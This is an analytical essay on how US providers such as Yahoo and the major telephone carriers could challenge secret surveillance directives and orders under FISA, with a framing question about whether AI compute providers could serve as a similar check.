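# Provider challenges to surveillance directives, and whether compute providers could act as a similar check

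## How a provider comes to be the one who can object

A surveillance directive is a written government order that makes a company help with surveillance, without a separate court order for each person watched. The company that receives it, the provider, may run a telephone network, an email service or a file storage service. The provider must comply in secret so that the people under surveillance do not find out. It is often the only party outside government that knows of the order and has a right to challenge it in court. Most providers have complied quietly, but a few have used that right. Yahoo fought the US government over directives in 2007 and 2008, and Apple has contested a secret order in the United Kingdom.

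Proposals to make businesses report on computing power raise a similar question about AI. Chipmakers design or sell the processors on which developers train and run AI systems, and cloud operators rent them out. A government that wanted to know who was using these processors, and for what, would go to these companies first. Looking at a field that already has a procedure for resisting unlawful demands makes it easier to judge whether the companies could resist one, and whether they would want to. The most detailed such procedure is American, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which was in force from 2008 until a sunset provision repealed it on 12 June 2026.

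Directives were a later addition to FISA. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces the change. From 1978 the government had to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration collected communications outside that process. It brought the programme under the court's orders in January 2007, but by May the court was insisting on making the probable-cause finding for each target itself. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress passed a temporary statute that August and Section 702 the following July. From then on, the court approved a programme for up to a year at a time, and officials chose the targets, who had to be non-Americans reasonably believed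 to be abroad.

### From certification to directive

Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the process began when the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence gave the surveillance court a certification, a sworn and sealed document describing the programme. They attested that a significant purpose of the collection was to obtain foreign intelligence, that it would require a provider's help, and that it would comply with the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches. They attached targeting procedures, meant to keep the surveillance pointed at people outside the country, and minimisation procedures, which limited what agencies could keep and share about Americans. They did not have to identify the facilities or places where the collection would happen.

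A judge then had 30 days to review the package, and the government had to submit a new one each year. The judge checked that the certification contained everything Congress required and that the procedures, including those for searching the collected data, satisfied the statute and the Fourth Amendment. If the court found a fault, it could order the government to correct it within 30 days or stop the collection. Only the government could appeal such a ruling, and collection could continue during the appeal. In an emergency, the two officials could start collection before filing the certification, as long as they filed it within seven days. The court once described its review under Section 702 as "narrowly circumscribed", and neither providers nor targets had a right to take part in it.

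The directive came next, and no judge signed it. The same two officials could order a company in writing to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, but only if the company was an electronic communication service provider. The U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* defined that category to include telephone carriers, email and messaging services, remote storage and processing companies, and, after Congress widened it in 2024, many businesses that merely have access to equipment carrying or storing communications.

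The order came with three further terms. The first, the gag, required the provider to help in a way that protected the secrecy of the collection, and to store any records it chose to keep about that help under security rules that the two officials approved. The second required the government to pay the provider the prevailing rate for its help. The third barred customers from suing the provider in any court for help given in accordance with a directive.

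Congress added a second layer of immunity in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*. If a customer sued, the Attorney General could certify that the company had acted under a directive or one of several other kinds of authority, or that it had not helped at all. The judge then had to dismiss the case promptly unless the certificate lacked substantial evidence, without considering whether the surveillance was lawful. If the Attorney General declared that disclosure would harm national security, the judge read the certificate privately and could not reveal which ground it rested on. A customer could therefore lose without learning whether the company had handed over her messages. The same law barred states from investigating a provider's alleged assistance or penalising the provider for it.

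Under these terms, a company that complied got its costs back and faced no lawsuits from customers, who would not have heard of the directive anyway. There are decent reasons for each term. For example, it would be unfair to compel a firm's help and then leave it to pay the costs or damages. But together the terms removed most of the commercial pressure that might lead a company to question whether an order was legal. A company might still object on principle, because it worried about its reputation if the secret came out, or because a directive was so burdensome that the payment did not cover the trouble.

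### Two ways into court

A provider that wanted to object could petition the surveillance court to modify the directive or set it aside. The presiding judge had 24 hours to assign the petition to another judge, who had five days to complete an initial review. If the arguments were frivolous, the assigned judge immediately denied the petition and ordered the provider to comply. Otherwise, the judge reviewed the petition in full and had to rule within 30 days of the assignment. The judge could grant the petition only after finding that the directive violated the requirements of Section 702 or was "otherwise unlawful". The second ground allowed constitutional arguments, but not objections that a directive was unwise or bad for business.

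A provider could also get to court by refusing to comply. The Attorney General could then file a motion to compel, asking the court to order the company to obey. The judge again had 30 days to decide, and had to grant the order if the directive met the statute's requirements and was otherwise lawful. Both routes raised much the same legal question, but they differed in who filed first and perhaps in how the company looked to the judge.

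The penalty on either route was contempt of court, and the statute didn't specify an amount. But contempt applied to disobeying the judge's order, and there was no separate punishment for ignoring the directive itself. A provider could therefore get something close to pre-compliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker examines a demand before the recipient must obey or face punishment. It fell short of full pre-compliance review because the directive required help immediately, stayed in full effect unless the judge explicitly changed it, and was not suspended by any clause while a petition was pending. A company that held out risked ending up in an uncomfortable position before the court heard it.

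Either the company or the government could appeal a loss to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case, with the record sent under seal. The statute did not automatically excuse a provider from complying during its appeal. Any judge of either court could extend the 30-day limit for good cause, as long as the extension was consistent with national security.

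The provider's limited access to the government's case was a bigger handicap. Every petition was filed under seal, and whenever the government asked, the court had to review all or part of a government filing ex parte, meaning that the judge saw it and the provider did not. The provider knew what the directive demanded, but it had no guarantee of seeing the certification, the targeting procedures or the classified facts that the government said justified them. It might therefore have to argue that safeguards were inadequate without having seen them.

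Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to appoint amici curiae, outside advisers with security clearances, in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. An amicus may argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain a technology to the judge, who would otherwise often hear only from the government. The judge decides whether an appointment is appropriate. An amicus does not represent the provider or the person under surveillance, and cannot start a case.

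### Why the person watched can rarely sue

The people under surveillance would more naturally be the ones to object. On the day Section 702 became law, a group of American lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations who often spoke with foreigners likely to interest US intelligence asked a federal court to strike it down. A trial judge found that they lacked standing, the requirement that a person who sues must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a real injury that a court can remedy. An appeals court disagreed because it thought there was an objectively reasonable likelihood that the government would intercept their calls and emails. In February 2013, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. Justia's *In Re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2013) reproduces the full opinion, which Facebook's lawyers filed as an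 exhibit in a privacy suit against the company.

Justice Samuel Alito, for the majority, held that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that this one depended on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts and use Section 702 rather than another method. The surveillance court would have to approve, and the interception would have to succeed and capture the plaintiffs' own conversations. The plaintiffs had no evidence for any of these steps because the facts they needed were secret. Alito stressed the choice of method because even someone who could prove that an interception was coming could not trace the injury to Section 702 if the government might have used another power.

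As a fallback, the plaintiffs argued that they were already injured because they were spending money on precautions, such as flying abroad to talk in person. Alito replied that people "cannot manufacture standing" by paying to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. He also rejected a suggestion from the hearing that the government might tell a judge privately whether it was listening to these plaintiffs. A terrorist could then file a suit and learn from the judge's next ruling whether he was under surveillance.

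Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent considered each of the guesses and found most of them close to certain. Section 702 covered the plaintiffs' kind of conversations and earlier law did not, which partly answers the point about other methods. The government had a strong motive to listen to people who were talking with the families and associates of terrorism suspects, and it plainly had the capacity. It had also done so before. One plaintiff, the lawyer Scott McKay, reported that under the older law officials had intercepted some 10,000 telephone calls and 20,000 emails involving a single client. As for the court's approval, judges granted 1,674 of 1,676 surveillance applications in 2011, and the government withdrew the other two. That count covers individual applications rather than yearly certifications, so it is only indirect evidence. Breyer also argued that certainty had never been the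 test. He gave the example of homeowners who fear that a badly built dam will flood them, whose case a court would hear even if the risk were 60 per cent rather than 90.

Breyer seems to have the better argument on likelihood, since it is hard to believe that none of these people would ever be overheard. Alito's argument is stronger on the burden of proof, because a plaintiff has to show specific facts and Breyer offers inferences, though good ones. But under a secret programme an outsider will only ever have inferences, so a standard that requires more excludes nearly everyone the programme affects.

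The plaintiffs argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. Alito replied that the absence of any other plaintiff is no legal reason to find standing, and that there were in fact other routes to review. The surveillance court examined the certifications. The government had to notify anyone against whom it meant to use Section 702 evidence, and that person could then challenge the collection. A provider that received a directive could also contest it before the surveillance court. Yahoo had already done so under the temporary 2007 statute and lost, though its name was still secret when Alito wrote.

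The Court mentioned providers as reassurance, not as a condition of its ruling. Its first answer was enough by itself, so *Clapper* would stand even if no provider ever objected. Breyer did not discuss the provider route, so the Court never tested how well it would work as a check. The other two routes have obvious gaps. No one has a right to oppose the government in the yearly review, and the notice rule helps only people whom the government decides to take to court or bring before an agency, which leaves out most targets of foreign intelligence and most people who talk to them.

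The law firm ZwillGen soon concluded, in *Supreme Court Finds No Standing to Challenge FISA/FAA Directives*, that only providers could challenge the surveillance when it was ordered, rather than when its results turned up in a prosecution. In June 2013, as the press was revealing several secret programmes, the Congressional Research Service warned in *Foreign Surveillance and the Future of Standing to Sue Post-Clapper* that new suits might meet the same difficulties. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, met them when it sued over "Upstream" surveillance, which drew on the cables that carry internet traffic. According to *Clapper v. Amnesty Int'l USA*, a page by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, a judge found that Wikimedia could not show that anyone had intercepted its communications, and that national security barred the case from going further anyway.

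### Weaker protection for records

Another obstacle besides standing is that American constitutional law has long protected the records a company keeps about its customers less than the contents of messages. Under the third-party doctrine, a person has no legitimate expectation of privacy in information he or she "voluntarily turns over to third parties", as Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes from *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). *Smith* concerned dialled telephone numbers, and *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned cheques and deposit slips at a bank. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where police had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of a robbery suspect's location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, because the records gave a detailed log of his movements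 and because nobody really chooses to share such data by carrying a phone. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court extended the limit to about two hours of location data held by Google, and likened that data to emails and documents, which users regard as their own even on a company's servers. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) takes the ruling to cast serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information in general, but the Court did not overrule *Smith* or *Miller*.

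The old rule therefore still applies to ordinary business records, such as who paid, when and how much. Even a customer who learned of a demand for these records might have no constitutional claim to bring. The company holding them may have rights of its own, as the business compelled to produce them, but those rights protect the company's interest, which may differ from the customer's.

### Questions to ask of each challenge

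The challenges that providers have brought differ in country, statute and outcome. Five questions make them easier to compare.

1. Who may object? Under Section 702 it was the provider that received the directive, and even that could be in dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, records that in 2022 a surveillance court judge agreed with an unnamed company that it did not count as an electronic communication service provider for some of what its directive covered.

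2. What is the objector allowed to see? A company that cannot read the government's evidence can still argue about the meaning of a statute. It will struggle to show that a search is unreasonable on the facts.

3. What does objecting cost? Lawyers' fees are the smallest part of it for a large firm. Contempt penalties can be much larger, and the government on the other side may also be a customer or a regulator.

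4. What can the court order? A judge who set aside a Section 702 directive freed one company from one order. The certification stayed in place, and so did the directives to everyone else.

5. Does a win last? The government can appeal, write a new directive that avoids the fault, or ask the legislature to change the law, which is what Congress did in 2024 after the unnamed company had won.

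## Yahoo refuses to comply, 2007–2008

Yahoo was the first company to take a directive to the Court of Review, whose only previous case was a government appeal in 2002. The government had issued the directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary statute of August 2007 that preceded Section 702. The Act worked much like Section 702 but protected Americans less. Officials could target anyone they reasonably believed to be abroad, including US citizens and permanent residents, whereas Section 702 let them target only foreigners. The surveillance court had to review only the procedures for establishing that targets were abroad, and it could reject them only for clear error. It had 180 days from the date the Act took effect to finish this review, but companies had to comply with directives immediately.

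The government served its directives on Yahoo in 2007, on dates that remain secret. The directives required the company to supply "all information, facilities, and assistance necessary" to collect foreign intelligence from its customers' accounts. Yahoo could have petitioned the surveillance court to set them aside, but instead it refused to comply. On 21 November, the government filed a motion to compel.

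Yahoo accepted that the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners abroad, who would probably make up most of the targets. The Department of Justice conceded that the directives would also reach at least some communications in which Americans had a legitimate expectation of privacy. The dispute was therefore about Americans abroad whom officials might target, and Americans anywhere who exchanged emails with a target.

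### Five months on paper

Judge Reggie Walton decided the motion without a hearing. In December the government gave him, ex parte, a classified appendix containing the certifications and the procedures behind them, and Yahoo did not object at first. The government then amended the certifications and added new procedures, including a role for the FBI, without properly informing Walton until he ordered it to. He wrote that it had acted "inexplicably" and that its missteps had greatly delayed the case. When an updated appendix arrived in February 2008, Yahoo asked for a copy redacted to match its lawyers' security clearance. Walton did not order one because the Act did not require it, so Yahoo's lawyers had to argue against safeguards they had not read.

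Walton ruled for the government on 25 April 2008, in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc. Pursuant to Section 105B*. He complained that the Act was "hardly a model of legislative clarity or precision", but he rejected every objection Yahoo based on its wording. The Act had expired on 16 February, and Yahoo argued that his power to enforce the directives had expired with it. Walton pointed to a clause that kept existing directives in force. He reasoned that Congress could hardly have meant to leave them binding but unenforceable, or to release companies that had refused to comply while still binding those that had complied. The same question arose again when Section 702 lapsed in 2026.

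Yahoo also argued that it should not have to comply until the court had approved all of the government's procedures, and that the amended certifications required new directives. Walton replied that Congress had demanded help "immediately" while giving the court months to complete its review. He added that the amendments changed how officials chose accounts and handled what they collected, but not what Yahoo had to do. Both answers fit the statute's text fairly well. But they meant that a provider had to obey before any judge had finished checking the safeguards, and that officials could change those safeguards after serving the directive.

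Walton attached conditions to his order. According to Yahoo's opening brief on appeal, the government had to follow a procedure under which the Attorney General approved each American target, renew that approval every 90 days, keep its amendments in force and tell the court about any change to an authorisation. The government had already promised much of this in its own papers, but Yahoo's refusal got those promises written into a court order, a modest gain that compliance would not have brought.

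### The price of an appeal

Yahoo filed for review on 5 May and the next day asked Walton to suspend his order in the meantime. The Department of Justice responded with the *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, requesting a fine of at least $250,000 a day if Walton refused the suspension and Yahoo did not begin to comply within 24 hours. The department also asked that the fine double each successive week, as DW reported in *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014). Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, mentioned only the daily figure when he described the threat years later, according to PBS.

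The weekly doubling of the fine mattered much more than the initial rate of $250,000 a day. Yahoo would have owed $1.75 million for the first week, a total of $26.25 million after four weeks and about $1.79 billion after ten. Had the fine begun in mid-May, the total would have passed $28 billion by the time the Court of Review ruled on 22 August. A flat fine over the same period would have come to about $25 million, which a large company might have paid on principle. A judge would surely have stepped in before the larger sum fell due, but no board could have planned on that.

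Walton refused the suspension, and Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt. It then asked the Court of Review for a suspension. The judges put off deciding while Yahoo continued to comply, and in August they denied the request as moot because they had already ruled on the appeal. Yahoo therefore had something close to pre-compliance review during the five months between the motion to compel and Walton's order, when refusing cost it little beyond lawyers' fees, but not during the appeal.

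### Why Yahoo could speak for its customers

It was unclear whether Yahoo could appeal. Congress had expressly given a right of appeal to companies that petitioned against a directive, but Yahoo had instead waited for the government to go to court. Yahoo argued that its opposition to the government's motion was equivalent to a petition, and that letting only the government appeal would deny the company due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In the Department of Justice's *Ex Parte Brief for Respondent*, the government rejected the due process argument but agreed that the two routes seemed equivalent. The judges also found them equivalent, so later providers could wait for the government to go to court without losing their right to appeal.

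The government disputed Yahoo's right to rely on its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. Officials would read the customers' messages, not Yahoo's own, and a litigant ordinarily cannot assert someone else's rights. A criminal defendant, for example, cannot have evidence excluded on the ground that the police found it by illegally searching another person. The government also cited *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court refused to let banks assert their customers' Fourth Amendment claims against a duty to report transactions.

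Walton answered that these cases set out a default rule, which Congress may change. Under the Protect America Act he could enforce a directive only if it was "otherwise lawful", and he thought that a directive violating anyone's Fourth Amendment rights plainly was not. The banking statute had given the banks no similar basis for a challenge. He also reasoned that customers would rarely learn of the surveillance unless the government used the results against them, so a provider's challenge would "generally be the only possible means" of protecting their rights. He admitted that the court might sometimes have few facts before it.

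The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (Judges Selya, Winter and Arnold) upheld him on this point in *In re Directives* (2008). They found that Yahoo had an injury of its own, as the Constitution requires of a litigant, because the directives burdened it with helping the surveillance and a court could lift that burden. Congress had also said that a recipient "may challenge the legality of that directive" without limiting the grounds, so a company could argue that a directive was illegal because of what it did to somebody else.

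This was the most useful thing Yahoo won. Providers could rely on the same reasoning under Section 702, where Congress again let them contest a directive as unlawful. But the reasoning depends on that wording, so a company challenging a reporting duty under a statute without it would have to start from *California Bankers*, and would need either a right of its own or another way around the default rule.

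### From the statute to its application

Yahoo described its case as a facial challenge, which attacks a statute as written, regardless of how it is applied. The government called it an as-applied challenge, which asks only whether the statute is unconstitutional as applied in the case before the court. The judges agreed with the government because they had a record of how officials had used the Act against Yahoo and did not want to guess about other uses. Yahoo would have to show "more than a theoretical risk" that the Act could be misused.

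Yahoo had argued that the Act let officials target an American abroad without any finding that he or she worked for a foreign power. Walton agreed that it did. But the officials had committed in the certifications to follow section 2.5 of Executive Order 12333, the presidential order on intelligence activities, which requires the Attorney General to find probable cause that an American target is a foreign power or its agent. In an as-applied challenge, that commitment could make up for the lack of such a requirement in the Act.

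Yahoo's facial challenge was weak because such a challenge fails if the statute has any constitutional use, and Yahoo had conceded that the government could lawfully target foreigners abroad. But while both sides could read the statute, only the government could read all the papers showing how officials applied it.

### An exception to the warrant requirement

Courts usually read the Fourth Amendment to require a warrant from a judge before a search. Yahoo mainly argued that there was no exception for foreign intelligence, or at least none that covered Americans using communications facilities inside the United States. The Supreme Court had never recognised such an exception. In 1972 it required warrants for surveillance of purely domestic threats but left open the rule for foreign powers and their agents. The Court of Review had come close to recognising an exception in 2002, when it assumed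 that the President could conduct foreign intelligence searches without a warrant.

The judges now recognised an exception by analogy with the "special needs" cases, in which the Supreme Court had allowed searches without warrants, such as drug tests for high-school athletes and railway workers. Such a search must serve a purpose beyond ordinary crime control, and requiring a warrant must materially interfere with that purpose. The judges thought that foreign intelligence easily met the first condition. On the second, they found a "high degree of probability" that warrants would cause harmful delay, though the passages on either side of that explanation remain secret.

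Yahoo also argued that even if there was an exception, it should apply only where foreign intelligence was the primary purpose, as a federal appeals court had held in 1980. Otherwise, Yahoo said, investigators might use it to avoid the normal rules for criminal cases. The judges held that a *significant* foreign intelligence purpose was enough. They said that intelligence and law enforcement purposes are often impossible to separate, since catching a terrorist serves both. They also looked at the purpose of the programme as a whole and found no sign that it was mainly about ordinary crime.

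The analogy is weaker than the judges suggested. A drug test reveals one fact, and the athlete or worker knows about it, whereas reading someone's email reveals far more and happens in secret. Walton had recognized this problem. He compared the surveillance to listening to telephone calls and contrasted it with traffic checkpoints, where the need is great but the intrusion is small. The best reply is that the exception removes only the need for a warrant, and a court can still consider how intrusive the search is when deciding whether it is reasonable. This reply relies heavily on the court's reasonableness inquiry.

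Yahoo's point about American facilities got less attention. At the hearing in Providence, Rhode Island, on 19 June, the government's lawyer, Gregory Garre, said that collecting email at Yahoo's office in Sunnyvale, California, was no different from picking up satellite messages at a dish inside the United States. Agencies had done that for decades without anyone asking for a warrant. The judges in effect accepted his view by defining the exception according to the target's location. It covered foreign intelligence surveillance directed at foreign powers or their agents whom officials reasonably believed to be outside the country.

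### Weighing security against privacy

Having found that no warrant was required, the judges had to decide whether the surveillance was reasonable in all the circumstances. They had to weigh the government's interest against the intrusion and consider whether the safeguards were good enough to control error and abuse. They gave national security the highest importance. Yahoo did not seriously contest that importance, so the argument was about the safeguards.

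In the 2002 case, the Court of Review had considered six features of the older surveillance procedure: prior review by a judge, probable cause, particularity (identifying in advance whom or what the government will search), necessity, duration and minimisation. Yahoo argued that the Protect America Act lacked most of these and had nothing adequate in their place. The court denied that it had set a six-part test. It said that a procedure was easier to approve the more closely it resembled a warrant, but that no single feature was indispensable.

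The judges then found substitutes for most of the protections Yahoo said were missing. The Attorney General's finding under Executive Order 12333 took the place of a judge's finding of probable cause. Defence Department rules required officials to show why the surveillance was necessary and limited it to 90 days at a time. The minimisation procedures were almost identical to those the court had approved before. Other procedures, which officials had described in a classified affidavit, provided an equivalent of particularity. The judges concluded that the directives were lawful.

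Some of these substitutes protected fewer people than they might seem to. Officials applied the Executive Order procedure when they had reason to think that a target was American. Under Defence Department rules, they were to treat anyone who was abroad, or whose location they did not know, as a foreigner unless something suggested otherwise. In its *Motion for Leave to File Reply to the Government's Supplemental Briefing Instanter* of 30 June 2008, Yahoo pointed out that the government often knew a target only by an email address. An address does not reveal its owner's nationality, so surveillance of an American could begin without the finding that was supposed to make it constitutional. The judges did not answer this point in the published part of their opinion.

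### Evidence that Yahoo could not have

At the hearing, Yahoo's lawyer said the company did not object to minimisation and that its complaint was about particularity. The judges relied most on ex parte material when considering particularity. The procedures that met the complaint were in an appendix Yahoo had not received, and the government's brief described them only in more general terms. When Garre told the judges that specific factors limited officials' choice of targets, he referred them to a page of the ex parte appendix.

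The judges read these documents, and four of them, counting Walton, found the safeguards adequate. The government also had an understandable reason to hide its targeting methods from an email company. But an opponent looks for flaws that a judge reading alone may miss, as Yahoo had done with the email addresses, and in 2008 the court had no outside adviser to do this. Giving Yahoo's security-cleared lawyers a redacted copy would have been an easy partial remedy.

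The judges also faulted Yahoo for not showing "any actual harm", a serious risk of mistakes or wide scope for abuse. Evidence of harm would have been in the government's files. Yahoo had also refused to take part until the spring of 2008, so when it argued before Walton, no surveillance under its directives had taken place that could have caused harm. Any company that refuses in order to prevent harm will have the same problem. Asking for evidence of risk is fairer, but much of that evidence was also secret.

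Some evidence of risk did exist. According to emptywheel, a blog that covers surveillance law, the filings show that Yahoo raised concerns about inaccuracies in the first demands it received, and the court seems not to have grasped how serious they were. An FBI official's declaration, attached to the Department of Justice's *Ex Parte Supplemental Brief for Respondent* (2008), reported that a review in May had found an error rate of about 3.5 per cent. Redactions hide what counted as an error and how many requests the reviewers had checked, so the public version doesn't show whether the errors were a handful of typing mistakes or a long list of wrong accounts. The judges said only that some potential for error was no reason to strike down the surveillance, and that the older procedure with prior judicial review had also carried a risk of error.

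Yahoo had argued that leaving decisions entirely to the executive invited abuse. The judges called this "little more than a lament" about officials acting in bad faith. Courts presume that officials who obtain a warrant have acted properly unless somebody shows fraud or other misconduct, and the judges saw no reason not to extend that presumption to surveillance without a warrant.

Courts could hardly function if they assumed that every official was lying, but here the judges presumed good faith without the checks that help to justify doing so. When police have a warrant, a neutral judge has already examined their grounds, and a defendant may later get the chance to show that they misled the judge. In this case, no judge had examined the grounds for any individual target, and the targets would probably never know about the surveillance. The government's conduct in the case also gave some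 cause for caution, because it had changed the certifications during the litigation without properly telling the court. Walton did not accuse anyone of bad faith, but an official can mislead a judge without acting in bad faith.

### The assurance about a database

Untargeted Americans who wrote to a target would also have their messages collected. The judges dealt with this "incidental" collection in a few sentences. They said that lawful surveillance of a target does not become unlawful because it also collects the other side of the conversation, which is the usual rule for wiretaps. They added that the government had assured them it kept no database of incidentally collected information from untargeted Americans, and that they had seen nothing to contradict this. "On these facts" they found no violation.

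The blog emptywheel questioned this passage soon after the opinion became public, and again in *NSA Has a Database Problem* (2013). Later practice gives good reason to doubt it. Common Dreams (2017) described analysts searching data collected under Section 702 using Americans' names, which the FBI did routinely in ordinary criminal investigations. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, an outside adviser to the surveillance court, argued that the FBI's searches were unlawful, but the court disagreed. Incidentally collected messages have also turned up in prosecutions. The Second Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, described the case of Agron Hasbajrami, where most of the Section 702 surveillance at issue had captured him incidentally while officials were watching foreigners abroad.

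None of this proves that the assurance was false in 2008. The assurance concerned an earlier statute, and the government may have meant only that it kept no *separate* database of Americans' messages. It could then have stored those messages with everything else, and an official could still have searched for an American by name. If that is what the government meant, the assurance gave Americans little protection, because the harm to privacy comes from the searching. Yahoo could not have found out, because it knew what left its computers but not what happened afterwards. In the published opinion, the judges did not question the government further on the point.

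### One order in Yahoo's favour

Near the end of the hearing, Yahoo's lawyer gave an example of a privacy problem that could arise under the directives. The judges called it a "parting shot" and let the government answer in writing. The example is still classified, but the unredacted parts of the briefs show that it concerned a kind of information about Americans outside the country.

The government replied that the matter was hypothetical and that Yahoo had raised it too late. It said officials had never sought this information about an American from Yahoo, and had used the Act to seek it from anyone only once, with the personal approval of the FBI's General Counsel. Yahoo answered that it had devoted half of an earlier brief to the subject. Yahoo had received only a redacted copy of the government's filing. Its lawyers could see that the government had qualified one of its main claims,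 but they could not read the qualification.

Yahoo also made a more general argument about timing. The government issued a directive once and then sent the company daily lists of accounts, known as taskings. A provider could challenge the directive but not the taskings, so if judges refused to consider a problem until it had come up, the company would probably have no later chance to raise it. This argument seems right, and it identifies a serious defect in the procedure, because the law let the provider bring its challenge only before most of the relevant facts existed.

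The judges rejected the argument about the Americans abroad, saying that Yahoo was "firing blanks" because no such issue had arisen. But they ordered the government to notify Yahoo promptly if one did, which partly met the concern about timing. The judges put the details in the classified version of their opinion, so it is unclear what Yahoo could have done next. The emptywheel blog suggests that Yahoo's worry led Congress to add sections to the July 2008 law requiring court orders for targeting Americans abroad. That is possible, since Congress passed the law three weeks after the hearing, but the link is the blogger's inference.

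### Eight years to publication

The Court of Review published a redacted opinion on 15 January 2009, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Lawyers could now read the main holdings, including the one on standing, but the judges had redacted Yahoo's name because the executive branch had classified it. The court warned that anyone who disclosed the name might face contempt or criminal penalties.

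The ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reported that the government, with the court's permission, showed other technology companies documents from the litigation to persuade them to hand over data. The government can properly tell a company that a court has already rejected the argument it is considering. But these companies heard about the case from the winning side and could not discuss it with Yahoo or outside experts. Yahoo's defeat probably made further challenges less likely.

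The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B* describes the effort to make the case records public. On 14 June 2013, days after the first leaks from the National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden, Yahoo asked the surveillance court to publish its decision and other records. The motion went to Walton, the judge who had ruled against Yahoo in 2008. Later that month, the government told Yahoo that the company's name was no longer secret. In July, Walton ordered officials to review his ruling and the briefs for release, and they proposed to finish reviewing the main documents by late September.

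Unsealing the rest of the record took nearly three years. Walton paused his court's work in October 2013 so that the Court of Review could complete its own review. Yahoo released more than 1,500 pages on 11 September 2014. Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data* (2014) quotes Bell as saying then that parts of the record were "unknown even to our team". Yahoo then had to ask for the pause to end. The government argued that Walton's court need not look again at documents the higher court had dealt with. Yahoo objected that the earlier review had started from copies that were already redacted, and won. In February 2016 another judge, Thomas Hogan, questioned the government's proposed redactions, and the government reconsidered them. He unsealed the remaining documents on 27 April 2016, eight years after Walton's ruling, though some passages are still secret.

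The delay removed much of the case's value as a public check. Congress enacted Section 702 while the appeal was pending and extended it in December 2012, when the public still did not know about the proposed fine, the unannounced changes to the certifications or the error rate, the facts most relevant to whether providers could act as a safeguard. When the Supreme Court pointed to provider challenges in *Clapper* two months later, readers could check the legal reasoning in the 2009 opinion but could not see how the litigation had unfolded. The record eventually became useful. When Yahoo released the last documents, it argued that they showed the importance of the 2015 reform that gave the surveillance court outside advisers.

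Secrecy also weakened the incentive to fight. A company that resists a directive on its customers' behalf might gain some of their trust, which could offset part of the cost. Yahoo faced the fines in 2008 but could not tell its customers that it had resisted until the summer of 2013, after the press had named it as a participant in the surveillance.

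## The telephone companies and the bulk call-records orders, 2006–2015

Yahoo was unusual in objecting. From May 2006 until January 2014, the largest American telephone companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) records of nearly all their customers' calls, and none of them formally asked a court whether this was legal.

The surveillance court issued the orders under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001. Unlike directives, each order needed a judge's approval, but only the government appeared before the judge. Section 215 let the FBI apply for "any tangible things", including business records, if it gave reasonable grounds to believe that they were relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage. Congress did not define "relevant", and the legality of the programme came to depend on how broadly it could be interpreted.

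### What the carriers handed over

The programme began soon after the attacks of September 2001, on the executive's authority alone. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Application of the FBI for an Order Requiring the Production*, the surveillance court first approved it on 24 May 2006 and renewed it about every 90 days. Each time, a judge signed a primary order with rules for the government, and the carriers received secondary orders listing what they had to produce.

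The *FISCR 18-01 Amicus Appendix* (2018) reproduces the primary order of October 2013, which required carriers to send the NSA an electronic copy of all their call detail records every day. The records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, and identified the handset and the SIM card. They did not include the content of calls, customers' names and addresses, or the location of mobile phones.

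Officials never published the number of customers affected, but they told Congress in 2011 that the orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including local ones. EFF's *Request for Judicial Notice* (2015), a court filing by a digital rights group, identifies the companies from released documents as AT&T, Verizon, Verizon Wireless and Sprint, which together served a large share of the country.

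The court restricted how the NSA could use the records. Analysts had to start from a number they reasonably suspected of links to a listed terrorist group. They could then follow its contacts outwards for three steps, which the court cut to two in February 2014. Even so, if every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, two steps would take in about 10,000 numbers and three steps about a million.

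### A right that nobody used

A carrier could petition the surveillance court to modify an order or set it aside, and the court's 2006 procedures gave the carrier 20 days to do so. A judge had 72 hours to decide whether the petition was frivolous and, if it was not, had to consider it promptly. Congress later provided the same legal test and route of appeal for Section 702 directives.

In July 2013, a month after the press revealed the programme, the Senate Judiciary Committee asked the court how often companies had appeared before it. Walton (2013), by then its presiding judge, replied that no recipient of a Section 215 production order had ever filed a petition. No company had challenged a Section 702 directive either in the five years since that law passed. Yahoo's was the only case in which a company had contested the substance of a directive.

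Judge Claire Eagan confirmed the point about Section 215 in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion* (2013), issued in August to explain why she had renewed the programme the month before. She also used the right to petition to support her reading of the statute. Criminal investigators who wanted the same records by court order had to give specific facts showing that the records were relevant and material. Section 215 required less, and Eagan reasoned that Congress had made up for this with limits on how the government used the records and with "a substantial and engaging adversarial process". She acknowledged that no company had ever started that process. After seven years without a single petition, the right did little to offset the low standard of relevance, though a right can be valuable even if it is seldom used.

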